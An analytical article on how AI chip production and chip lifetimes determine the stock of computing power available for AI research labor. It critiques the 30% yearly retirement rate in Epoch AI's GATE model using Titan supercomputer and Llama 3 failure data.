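# Chip lifetimes and the growth of AI research labor

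## How chip output becomes a stock of AI researchers

AI research labor is the work that AI systems do to help develop new AI systems, such as writing the code for an experiment or analysing its results. These systems are trained models, which work only while they run on accelerators. Accelerators are processors built for AI workloads, including Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Running a trained model is called inference, to distinguish it from the training that produced the model.

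A laboratory can add an AI researcher without hiring anyone, by running another copy of a model it already has. Making the copy costs almost nothing, but the copy occupies chips for as long as it works, so the number of AI researchers at work on a given day depends on the chips in service that day. Those chips were produced over several years, and they exclude any that their operators have removed. In economists' terms, chip output is a flow, and the amount of AI research labor depends on the stock of chips in service.

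AI labor could grow much faster than human labor. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that, unlike the human population, the number of AI chips can double in a year. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) using today's most capable models. Their estimate covers production, not how long the chips stay in use, which is usually put at three to six years.

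### From chips to researchers

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the output of one human researcher over the same period. Four quantities determine how many of them there are:

researcher-equivalents = working stock × share given to research × work per unit of computing power ÷ work of one human researcher

In symbols:

R = K × s × w ÷ h

The working stock K is the computing power of all chips in service. The share s is the fraction of K that runs AI researchers rather than customers' chatbots, the training of new models, or the researchers' own experiments. In a day, a unit of computing power does an amount of work w, and a human researcher does an amount h. To compare the two, analysts often count tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

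*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how many human-level AI systems might exist at first, uses the same method, dividing the available computing power by the amount one system needs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does this division separately for each kind of task, because harder tasks need more computing power per worker.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts measure K in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than as a count of chips. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. AI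 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a measure that also accounts for the length of the numbers, but according to Epoch AI, the choice of measure makes no difference in most cases.

The H100-equivalent leaves out a chip's memory size, its memory speed and the links between chips, all of which affect how many agents the chip can serve at once. Li took these into account in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power.

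Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in autumn 2025 by dividing the compute available for inference by the compute needed per token. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used some 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference, with the rest going to training and experiments. The inference share could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

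The number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work is harder to estimate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI's chips did the work of 80 million people. But a token of human thought and a token from GPT-5 may not do the same amount of work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, drawn from a study by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. That comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens over a working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined both approaches to estimate 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the chips' computing power by a guess at that of the human brain gives only about 100,000.

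These estimates vary so widely that nobody knows how much AI labor there is. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers covers labor on tasks that GPT-5 could already perform, so it is not an estimate of the number of researchers. David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "not yet" when they considered whether AI can automate AI research and development in Epoch AI's newsletter in October 2026. R also measures labor rather than discoveries, and more researchers need not produce proportionally more research. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, which appears on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining the results could limit what they achieve.

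### What makes the number grow

The uncertainty does much less damage to a question about growth. Suppose that an analyst sets h ten times too low. The count of researchers is then ten times too high this year and ten times too high next year, and the growth between the two years still comes out right. Only changes in the four quantities matter:

g(R) = g(K) + g(s) + g(w) − g(h)

Here g is the growth rate of the quantity in brackets. Adding the rates is exact if they are continuously compounded; yearly multiples have to be multiplied instead. If, in a year, the stock triples, the share given to research rises by half, and each unit of computing power does twice as much work, then the number of researcher-equivalents grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9, provided that human researchers work as they did before.

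The share s can rise steeply from a low start, but it cannot pass 100%. Josh You describes a similar ceiling in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Two companies that together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and expand it 33% faster than the world as a whole, use about 80% within five years. Soon afterwards they can grow no faster than the total does. (For a single company, K is the computing power that it uses and not what it owns: OpenAI and Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out, mostly rent theirs.)

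Work per unit of computing power, w, rises when programmers get more out of the same hardware. In *GATE*, a software improvement raises the output of every chip in service, old or new, while a hardware improvement arrives only with new chips. The value of w also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with the same type of model, depending on the length of the text in each request. The same chips can therefore run fewer AI researchers when the work involves reading long files than when it involves answering short questions.

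Chip lifetimes affect the remaining term, the growth of the stock. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The first number describes a stock and the second a flow, which can grow at different rates, but the numbers also cover different periods, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

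### From one year's stock to the next

The rule that connects them is bookkeeping:

this year's stock = last year's stock + output − retirements

Retirement means permanently removing a chip from service, whether or not it still works. The table shows a hypothetical fleet over four years. Chip output doubles every year, while retirements start small and rise.

| Year | Stock at start | Output | Retirements | Stock at end | Researcher-equivalents at end |
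|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 180 | 200 | 30 | 350 | 35,000 |
| 3 | 350 | 400 | 50 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 700 | 800 | 100 | 1,400 | 140,000 |

*All numbers are invented. Stock, output and retirements are in thousands of H100e. The last column assumes that 1% of the stock runs AI researchers and that each H100e does the work of ten of them.*

The operator retires 200,000 H100e over the four years. Without retirements, the fleet would end at 1.6 million H100e and support 160,000 researcher-equivalents, so retirements reduce the final workforce by an eighth.

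Retirements do not always slow the growth of the stock. In the first year the stock grows by 80%, compared with 100% without retirements. In the fourth year it doubles either way, from 700 to 1,400 with retirements and from 800 to 1,600 without. The growth rate is output minus retirements, divided by the previous year's stock. Retirements subtract from growth, but they also leave a smaller stock, so the next year's output adds proportionally more to it. With retirements, the fourth year's output equals 114% of the existing stock, and retirements remove 14%. Without them, the same output equals 100% of a larger stock.

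Forecasters often don't know how many chips retire each year, so *GATE* removes a fixed percentage of the stock instead. Installation delays can also make the working stock much smaller than total sales, because a chip can't be used until it is installed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

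### Four lives of one chip

The number of chips retired in a given year depends on how long chips last, which people use to mean at least four different things. In another invented example, a cloud company buys a single chip for $30,000 and installs it in January 2024.

By 2026 the chip's resale price has halved, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The chip has lost value through obsolescence, but it still performs as many operations per second as it did on its first day. The rent it earns also keeps falling. At the end of 2027, after four years, the rent no longer covers electricity and upkeep, so the chip's economic life is over.

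But the company has promised the chip to a customer until the end of 2028, so it keeps the chip running at a small loss until then and removes it afterward. The chip's service life, from installation to retirement, is five years. It could easily have been shorter. If the data center had run out of electrical power in 2026, the company might have removed the chip while it still made money, to make room for a newer one that made more.

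The company had planned to spread the $30,000 over six years in its accounts, at $5,000 a year. This period is the chip's accounting life, which company reports call "useful life". When the chip leaves the rack, the books still show it at $5,000, and the company has to write off whatever part of that it cannot recover by selling the chip. The chip has not physically failed by then. If it had kept running, a memory fault would have stopped it in 2032, after eight years.

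The chip lasted four, five, six or eight years, depending on the definition of "lifetime". Estimates of three to six years for AI chips often use different definitions. An analyst who says three years may mean the period in which a chip can be rented out at a profit, while a company that reports six means the period over which it depreciates the chip in its accounts, so the two may not disagree about any fact. Epoch AI calls the exact lifetime of AI hardware "a matter of controversy", and some of that controversy probably arises because people use the word to mean different things.

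Of the four lifetimes, only the service life appears in the stock rule. Physical failure sets an upper limit on it, because a broken chip that nobody repairs has left service. Once a chip's economic life ends, its owner has a reason to retire it, but may not do so immediately. The accounting life does not take chips out of service, but it affects a company's reported profits and so perhaps how many new chips it buys.

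If chips stay in service for three years instead of six, the working stock is smaller at every date, so fewer AI researchers can work at once. Whether AI research labor also grows more slowly is a separate question, and the answer for the invented fleet differed between its first year and its fourth. Answering it for real fleets requires knowing the actual pace of chip output and the age at which chips leave service.

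## The GATE model and its retirement rate of 30% a year

*GATE* removes a fixed 30% of the stock of chips each year. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025. Users choose values for quantities such as the price of computing power or the difficulty of automating a job, and the model calculates how much an ideal planner would invest in AI each year. Most of the model concerns labor and economic output, but two equations describe how computing power accumulates, and the retirement rate δ appears in both.

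### The equation for the stock

The first equation is the bookkeeping rule for the stock, written for continuous time:

change in stock = investment × hardware efficiency − δ × stock

In symbols:

dK/dt = I × H − δ × K

K is again the working stock, here measured in operations per year (Epoch AI writes it as Q). I × H is chip output, and δ × K is retirements.

Hardware efficiency H is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform. Epoch AI sets its starting value at 10¹⁸, roughly what an H100 provides per dollar at a price of $30,000 to $40,000. The model starts with spending of $200 billion a year, enough to buy about six million H100s at that price.

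The planner gets fewer chips than this, because GATE includes an extra cost for fast expansion. This cost represents the time and specialised equipment needed to build chip factories, and it rises steeply with the size of the purchase relative to the existing stock. At the default settings, chips cost about a third more than their ordinary price when added at a yearly rate of 10% of the stock, and ten times the ordinary price at a rate of 100%. The I in the equation is the value of the chips at their ordinary price.

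The last term removes chips. At δ = 0.3, 74% of a purchase is still in service after one year, 41% after three years, 17% after six and about 1% after fifteen. The first-year loss is 26% rather than 30% because the rate applies to a shrinking amount. The rate does not depend on a chip's age, so a chip installed last week is as likely to leave service tomorrow as one installed five years ago. GATE's default rate for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, is 6.5%.

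### Better software and better hardware

The second equation multiplies the stock by software efficiency, S, to get what Epoch AI calls effective compute, C. This S is different from the lowercase s in the equation for researcher-equivalents. It starts at 1 and rises as programmers find ways to get the same result with fewer operations. If S reaches 2, the same stock of chips provides twice as much effective compute as it did at the start.

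C = K × S can change because the stock changes or because the software does. Adding the two effects gives:

change in C = C × growth rate of S − δ × C + I × H × S

The first term is the gain from software on the chips already in service, the second is the loss from retirement, and the third is the contribution of new chips. (GATE also limits usable computing power by the amount of heat the Earth can shed, but that limit is about 300 million times the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so it makes no difference here.)

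In this equation, software improvements apply to every chip a laboratory owns, while hardware improvements apply only to chips it buys afterward. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, spends enough each year to buy 50 more, and retires no chips. If software efficiency doubles on 1 January, its effective compute rises to 200 that day and reaches 300 by the end of the year as new chips arrive. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, its effective compute is still 100 on 1 January, but that year's spending buys 100 units instead of 50, so it ends the year with 200.

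Software efficiency also grows faster than hardware efficiency at GATE's starting values. Its continuous growth rate is 0.7 a year, which doubles it within a year, compared with 0.275 for hardware. A company that bought no chips would lose computing power at a rate of 0.3 and gain from software at 0.7, so its effective compute would still grow by about half in the first year. With a retirement rate of 0.05, it would grow by about 90%. At these rates, a shrinking fleet could run more AI researchers than it did a year earlier if each researcher needed the same amount of effective compute.

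### What a constant rate does to growth

Suppose that chip output grows at a steady rate g, and call its current yearly rate F. The chips made *a* years ago came from a smaller output, F × e^(−g × a), and a fraction e^(−δ × a) of them is still in service. Each vintage (all the chips installed at the same time) therefore contributes F × e^(−(g + δ) × a) to the stock. Adding up the vintages from the newest to the oldest gives:

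stock ÷ output = 1 ÷ (g + δ)

The right-hand side doesn't change over time, so the stock is a fixed multiple of output and grows at the same rate g. A higher retirement rate lowers the multiple but doesn't affect long-run growth.

Chip sales have recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is a continuous rate g of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. At that rate, the stock is 1 ÷ (0.92 + 0.3), or about 0.82 times yearly output, if δ = 0.3, and about 1.03 times yearly output if δ = 0.05. The second stock is 26% larger and could run 26% more AI researchers at once if the operators gave the same share of it to research. A stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year gains 26% in about three months, so a forecaster who used 0.3 when the true value was 0.05 would predict the right growth rate but place every milestone about three months too late.

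The fraction 1 ÷ (g + δ) is also the average age, in years, of the computing power in service. This age is about ten months at the higher retirement rate and a little over twelve months at the lower one. Better hardware therefore spreads quickly through a fast-growing fleet, mainly because new purchases are so large that they soon outweigh everything bought before. Removing old chips contributes little to this.

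The result requires both g and δ to stay constant for long enough. If δ rises, the stock grows more slowly until it reaches the new, lower multiple of output. The invented fleet in the previous section adjusted in a similar way, growing by 80% in its first year before settling at a doubling every year. With g = 0.92 and δ = 0.3, less than a tenth of the initial gap remains after two years. Retirement also matters more when output grows slowly, because δ is then a larger share of g + δ.

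The choice of δ matters more in GATE than in the simple calculation above, which holds chip output fixed. In GATE the planner controls spending, and fast expansion carries an extra cost that depends on the size of new purchases relative to the surviving stock. Faster retirement leaves a smaller stock, so the same purchases cost more. At the default settings and the same growth rate, a given budget buys about a third fewer chips with δ = 0.3 than with δ = 0.05. Because those chips are also retired sooner, the stock ends up only a little over half as large, a delay of about eight months instead of three. Long-run growth is still unaffected.

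### The supercomputer behind the number

Epoch AI derived the 0.3 from research on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. In GATE's appendix, Epoch AI cites this work for an average life of about 2.8 years before failure. It takes the reciprocal, 0.36, as the yearly failure rate and gives it as approximately 0.3.

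Titan's GPUs had an unusual history. Oak Ridge had to carry out three rounds of repairs, two on the mechanical assembly that held the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. The last round produced most of the evidence about lifetimes. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, describe how it came about. The machine began well, with one failure every seven days when its operators had expected one a day. In July 2015 the failures started to increase, and at their peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day. (A node is one of the small computers that make up the machine, and each of Titan's contained one GPU.)

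Two kinds of error marked a failing GPU. In a double-bit error, two bits in the GPU's memory flip at once, which error correction can detect but not repair. In an off-the-bus error, the main processor loses its connection to the GPU. A healthy GPU can also have a double-bit error, so Oak Ridge removed a GPU only after several double-bit errors. By then it might have ruined the work of several users.

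By late 2016, engineers had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, while the chip itself was sound. According to Oak Ridge, silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the card. The resistor was hard to repair, so staff had to replace the whole unit. Heat made the problem worse. GPUs high in a cabinet, where the cooling air arrived warm, failed sooner and more often than those near the bottom. Units that did more work also failed more often. Nvidia used age, position and exposure to heat to predict which units would fail, and at the peak its predictions covered more than 90% of the failures.

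Nvidia no longer made the K20X, which limited the number of replacements. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 units, starting with those that Nvidia considered most likely to fail. Zimmer and colleagues give approximate failure rates for the old and new units after that, and these can be converted to yearly rates:

| GPUs | Failures | Failures per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, first two years | 1 every 7 days | 0.3% |
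| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,188 old units, after the replacement | 5 a day | 20% |
| 9,500 new units | 1 a day | 4% |

*The yearly rates are simple arithmetic from the daily ones. The failures include errors after which a GPU could return to work.*

Even at the peak, Titan's failure rate was below the 30% a year that GATE applies to every chip at every age. The old units left after the replacement failed about five times as often as the new ones, yet Oak Ridge kept them in service. A job using 4,000 old units would have a failure every 11 hours on average, compared with every 57 hours on new ones. So Oak Ridge changed the order in which its software assigned nodes, to give the largest jobs more of the reliable units and leave the others for smaller jobs or work that needed no GPU.

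### Why a life of 2.8 years does not mean a loss of 30%

The Titan records also show why the reciprocal of 2.8 is misleading. Min, Hong and colleagues, including Ostrouchov, reanalysed the records in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), separating the GPUs installed before 2016 from the later replacements. Of the 19,319 earlier units, 3,093 had a double-bit failure and 1,127 an off-the-bus failure. The other 15,099, or 78%, had no recorded failure of either kind before they left service. Off-the-bus failures were most common at an age of around 3.5 years. Double-bit failures peaked at about the same age and again later, which may mean that they had two different causes.

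Epoch AI does not explain how it arrived at 2.8 years. If this is the average age of the units that failed, it leaves out most of the fleet. Suppose 22 of 100 light bulbs burn out over six years, at an average age of three years, and the other 78 still work at the end. The reciprocal of three years is 33% a year. But the 22 failures occurred over 534 bulb-years (22 × 3 + 78 × 6), so the failure rate was about 4% a year.

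Titan's failure rate was very similar, at about 4% a year, based on 4,220 failures over roughly 100,000 GPU-years. This estimate is crude because the GPU-years include later replacements and Oak Ridge removed many units before they could fail, which lowers the failure count. A broader measure counts every unit that left before the shutdown for any reason. Titan had room for 18,688 GPUs and the records cover more than 30,000, so more than 11,000 must have left early, or about 11% a year. That is still little more than a third of GATE's rate, even though a manufacturing fault forced the replacement of half of Titan's GPUs.

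Few of the replacement units failed, and Min and colleagues left them out of their model because there were too few failures to analyse by location. Epoch AI also mentions the replacements' better record in GATE's appendix, but states that units installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. They can't have lasted that long in Titan, which was retired on 2 August 2019 according to *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues. A unit installed in January 2017 would have served there for at most two years and seven months.

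### Failures in newer chips

AI companies now use much larger and hotter chips than the K20X, so Titan's low failure rate might not apply to them. The most widely quoted evidence comes from Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions, of which 220 came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. Commentators turn this into a yearly failure rate as follows:

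220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9% a year

The arithmetic is correct, but the 9% is a rate of interruptions, not retirements. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and regularly exchange results, so a fault in one chip can stop the whole job. The operator may then restart the chip, repair it or replace it. Only replacement could remove it from service for good, and a chip that fails twice counts twice. The 9% is therefore closer to an upper limit on retirements from failure during that run than to an estimate of them.

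Measurements from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, show how little computing time an error can cost. Delta uses H100s and A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia's AI chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) added up how long each GPU error lasted and found a total loss of 320 GPU-hours, equal to one GPU standing idle for 13 days. The longest-lasting 5% of errors caused 91% of that loss, so the operators could recover most of it by catching those errors sooner. The usual remedy is to reset the whole node, which puts its GPUs back to work. By comparison, a single GPU that leaves service permanently costs 8,760 GPU-hours in its first year, more than 27 times the loss from all of these errors. (The 320 hours do not include work that users had to repeat after a crash.)

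Neither source shows what happens as chips age. In its first two years, Titan had about one failure a week, which projected forward would mean losing about 0.3% of its GPUs a year. The corrosion appeared later, and failures peaked after about three and a half years of service. Meta's 54 days of data are too short to reveal a problem of this kind. The first H100s reached customers in late 2022, so only the oldest have now passed the age at which Titan's failures peaked.

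Data from 2026 have not settled the matter. *SSH-Net* (June 2026) presents a neural network for predicting failure times, and its GPU test again used Titan's 19,319 earlier units. It confirmed that GPUs at the top of a cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. There seem to be no public records that follow a large fleet of A100s or H100s from installation to removal, although the companies that own such fleets must have them. The available evidence suggests a failure rate well below 10% a year for chips in their first few years, but there is very little evidence about the fifth or sixth year.

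The formula for steady growth shows how much the choice between these rates matters when output grows 2.5 times a year:

| Source of the rate | δ | Stock ÷ yearly output | Compared with δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, recorded failures | 0.04 | 1.05 | 3 months ahead |
| Llama 3, GPU interruptions | 0.09 | 0.99 | 2.5 months ahead |
| Titan, all departures before the shutdown | 0.11 | 0.97 | 2 months ahead |
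| *GATE* | 0.30 | 0.82 | – |
| Reciprocal of 2.8 years | 0.36 | 0.78 | 3 weeks behind |

*Each row treats the rate as if it were a constant retirement rate, which overstates the effect of the interruptions.*

### Failure and obsolescence in one number

Epoch AI could reply that δ was meant to represent more than failure. In the main text of GATE, it attributes the high rate to both physical wear and technological progress, which can make hardware obsolete within a few years. In the appendix, however, it calculates the rate from failures only. If failures remove perhaps 5% of the stock a year, obsolescence would have to account for the other 25 percentage points.

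This defence is flawed because an obsolete chip still computes. Suppose a company buys 100 units of computing power this year and spends the same sum next year, when hardware efficiency is 32% higher (GATE's starting rate, compounded over a year). The second purchase brings 132 units, so if nothing breaks, the company has 232 units in service. The older chips have lost about 24% of their value, because the same computing power now costs that much less to buy new. This loss should be subtracted when valuing the chips in dollars. But GATE's stock is a number of operations, and subtracting 24 units from it would leave 208 when 232 are running. The equation already includes the newer chips' advantage, since a higher H raised the second purchase from 100 units to 132, and shrinking the old chips as well would count the same progress twice.

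A failure rate of 5% a year plus GATE's rate of hardware progress, 27.5%, comes to about 32%, which may be why 30% seems plausible at first. That would be a reasonable estimate of how fast a fleet loses value in dollars, but it is much too high for the loss of computing power if the chips stay in service.

A better defence is that operators do switch off working chips, usually to free electricity and space for newer ones. That computing power is then gone, so subtracting it from the stock double-counts nothing. Titan is an example. By the time it closed, Oak Ridge had a successor, Summit, with a planned speed of 200 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second) compared with Titan's 27. The shutdown took all of Titan's remaining GPUs out of service, including thousands that had never failed. Adding these to the units removed earlier gives more than 30,000 removals over roughly 100,000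 GPU-years, or about 30% a year. Counted this way, Titan does support GATE's number, although Epoch AI did not calculate it like this.

Even so, the rate does not apply to a growing fleet. Most of those departures happened on a single day, when the machine was more than six years old. In a fleet whose output grows 2.5 times a year, chips older than six years make up well under 1% of the computing power, so switching them all off would barely reduce the stock. A constant δ of 0.3 removes chips of every age in proportion to their share of the stock, and most of the stock is new. With the same growth in output, about 70% of the computing power that GATE removes comes from chips less than a year old. Some of these may fail, but few operators would scrap a working chip in its first year because something better had come out. Operators who replace obsolete chips generally start with the oldest,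 so a model of this needs a retirement age instead of a constant rate.

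## Epoch AI's chip count: three-year and six-year lives in a fast-growing fleet

A model with a retirement age requires the number of chips that entered service each year. Most chip designers do not disclose how many chips they sell, but they report revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the source of the H100-equivalent figures above, converts that revenue into chip counts.

### From revenue to chips

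The basic calculation is a division:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ its average price

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the quarterly revenue the company reports for "compute", which excludes most networking equipment. It subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia tells investors about its sales. It then divides each model's revenue by a price estimated from press and analyst reports.

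The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China, is a simple example. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. At roughly $12,200 each, that comes to 1.1 million chips. The database has about 960,000 for calendar year 2024, and Reuters reported an analysts' estimate of about a million. These chips add little computing power, because an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e.

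Epoch AI's results can also be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The shortfall of 460,000 Blackwell chips could equal as much as 1.2 million H100e, since each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

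Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7 that costs around $5,000 to make.

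The evidence for other designers is weaker. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei. For Amazon, it originally used satellite images and company statements about two large data centers to estimate that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had about 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted the lower figure, which removed about 700,000 H100e from its count. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out, such as Microsoft and Intel, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

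### Cumulative sales or chips in service

The published totals are cumulative sales. When the database was released in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e "sold or delivered". That total included Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025. The later total of about 20 million includes all of 2025.

The calculation behind these totals does not subtract old chips, though some of the accompanying text describes the totals as the global stock of computing power, or as the capacity "available". Epoch AI acknowledges in a methodology footnote that operators may already have retired some chips from 2022, and says it leaves out retirements and failures for simplicity. In a January 2026 analysis of the same data, it calls the effect negligible, because computing power grows far faster than it depreciates.

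Retirement does affect the count indirectly, through its starting date. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia series in 2022, reasoning that chips probably last three to six years and that earlier sales were small. This treats every older chip as already retired. Some of those chips are certainly less than six years old, so the starting date could make the total too low as a count of working chips, while not subtracting retired chips makes it too high.

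Both errors are small. In an earlier count, from the beginning of 2025, Epoch AI put all the Nvidia computing power installed by the end of 2021 at about 330,000 H100e. Even if all those chips were still running, adding them would raise the 20 million by less than 2%.

Estimating retirements from the sales figures leads to a similar answer. The rows of the table accompanying Epoch AI's January analysis add up to about 280,000 H100e sold in 2022 and 1.29 million in 2023. (These totals cover only Nvidia and Google, because data on the other designers start in 2024.) If every chip left service three years after its sale, the fleet would have lost the 2022 chips by the end of 2025, or 1.4% of the 20 million. By the end of 2026 it would also have lost the 2023 chips, for a combined loss of about 1.6 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million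 H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How Volta and Ampere faded from the fleet

The early-2025 count used a different method and did deduct retired chips. Epoch AI took a database of large AI data centers, worked out which Nvidia chips their operators had installed in each quarter, and compared the cost of those chips with Nvidia's revenue. The known data centers accounted for only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch AI scaled up the numbers, assuming the missing data centers had bought the same mix of chips. It estimated about 4 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 million, and growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019.

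These numbers are now history. They cover only Nvidia and stop at the end of 2024, before Blackwell chips appeared in the data. But they follow two generations of chips from dominance to near irrelevance:

| Fourth quarter of | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Total, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | – | 0.14 |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | – | 0.33 |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | – | 0.85 |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 1.4 |
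| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 3.9 |

*Shares of the installed computing power of Nvidia's data-center chips. Volta's main chip was the V100 and Ampere's the A100. Older chips make up the remainder, and the shares are rounded.*

Volta made up 95% of total computing power in the third quarter of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. Its own computing power peaked at about 110,000 H100e and then fell by about a quarter, to 81,000. If Epoch AI had removed no Volta chips, their share at the end of 2024 would have been 3% instead of 2%. Operators bought so many Hopper chips that Ampere's share fell from 87% to 21% in two years, even though its computing power dropped by only 8% from its peak.

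In both cases the generation fell below half of the total about four years after its introduction. These shares are almost no evidence of how long AI chips last, because Volta's share would have followed nearly the same path if its chips had lasted forever.

The modest declines in Volta and Ampere probably come from upgrades rather than failures, because Epoch AI removes a data center's old chips from its count when it records an upgrade. The figure for Pascal, the generation before Volta, does not change from mid-2018 to the end of 2024, although Epoch AI's assumption about failures implies that about nine in ten of those chips should have failed by then. Epoch AI seems to have deducted failures from the total but not from the figures for each generation.

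Epoch AI assumes that chip lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About 2% of chips then fail within two years, 9% within three, 25% within four and half within five. By contrast, GATE, which Epoch AI released at almost the same time, removes 26% of chips in their first year. Both draw on failures in the Titan supercomputer. For the chip count, Epoch AI combined Titan's average time between failures, given as 2.9 years per GPU, with an average of about nine years from Meta's Llama 3 training run, based on 268 GPU-related failures. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of the two.

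Epoch AI recognises that these averages are lower limits on how long a chip lasts, since many of the failures are not permanent. They also do not show how the risk of failure changes with age, so the shape of the curve is a guess. But the curve is probably more realistic than a constant rate, which removes many nearly new chips.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation with average lives of three and nine years to see how much the choice matters. The total was about 3 million H100e with a three-year life and about 4 million with either a five-year or a nine-year life. In all three cases, the total grew by a factor of 2.3 a year.

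The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the share of computing power lost to failures. If all the chips added in each calendar year entered service in the middle of that year, an average life of five years means that 3 to 4% of the computing power installed by the end of 2024 had already failed. With an average life of three years, the loss is about 17%. Growth at 2.3 times a year would replace even the larger loss in about three months. Most of the chips were too new to have failed under either assumption, because more than 60% of the computing power had arrived in 2024.

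### The effect of a fixed service life

In an analysis dated 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about 6-fold. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently started to ship its next chip, Rubin, and had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July.

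The older estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 also describes output. Its summary refers to total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The two rates differ at least partly because the older one includes the 2023 surge, so the gap between them is not evidence about chip retirements.

Suppose that chip designers sold 100 units of computing power in the past twelve months. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, they sold 40 units in the year before that, and 16, 6.4, 2.6 and 1.0 units in the four preceding years, from latest to earliest. If chips last exactly three years, the stock is 100 + 40 + 16 = 156 units. If they last six years, the three earlier years' chips add 10 units, for a total of 166, so doubling the service life makes the fleet about 6% larger.

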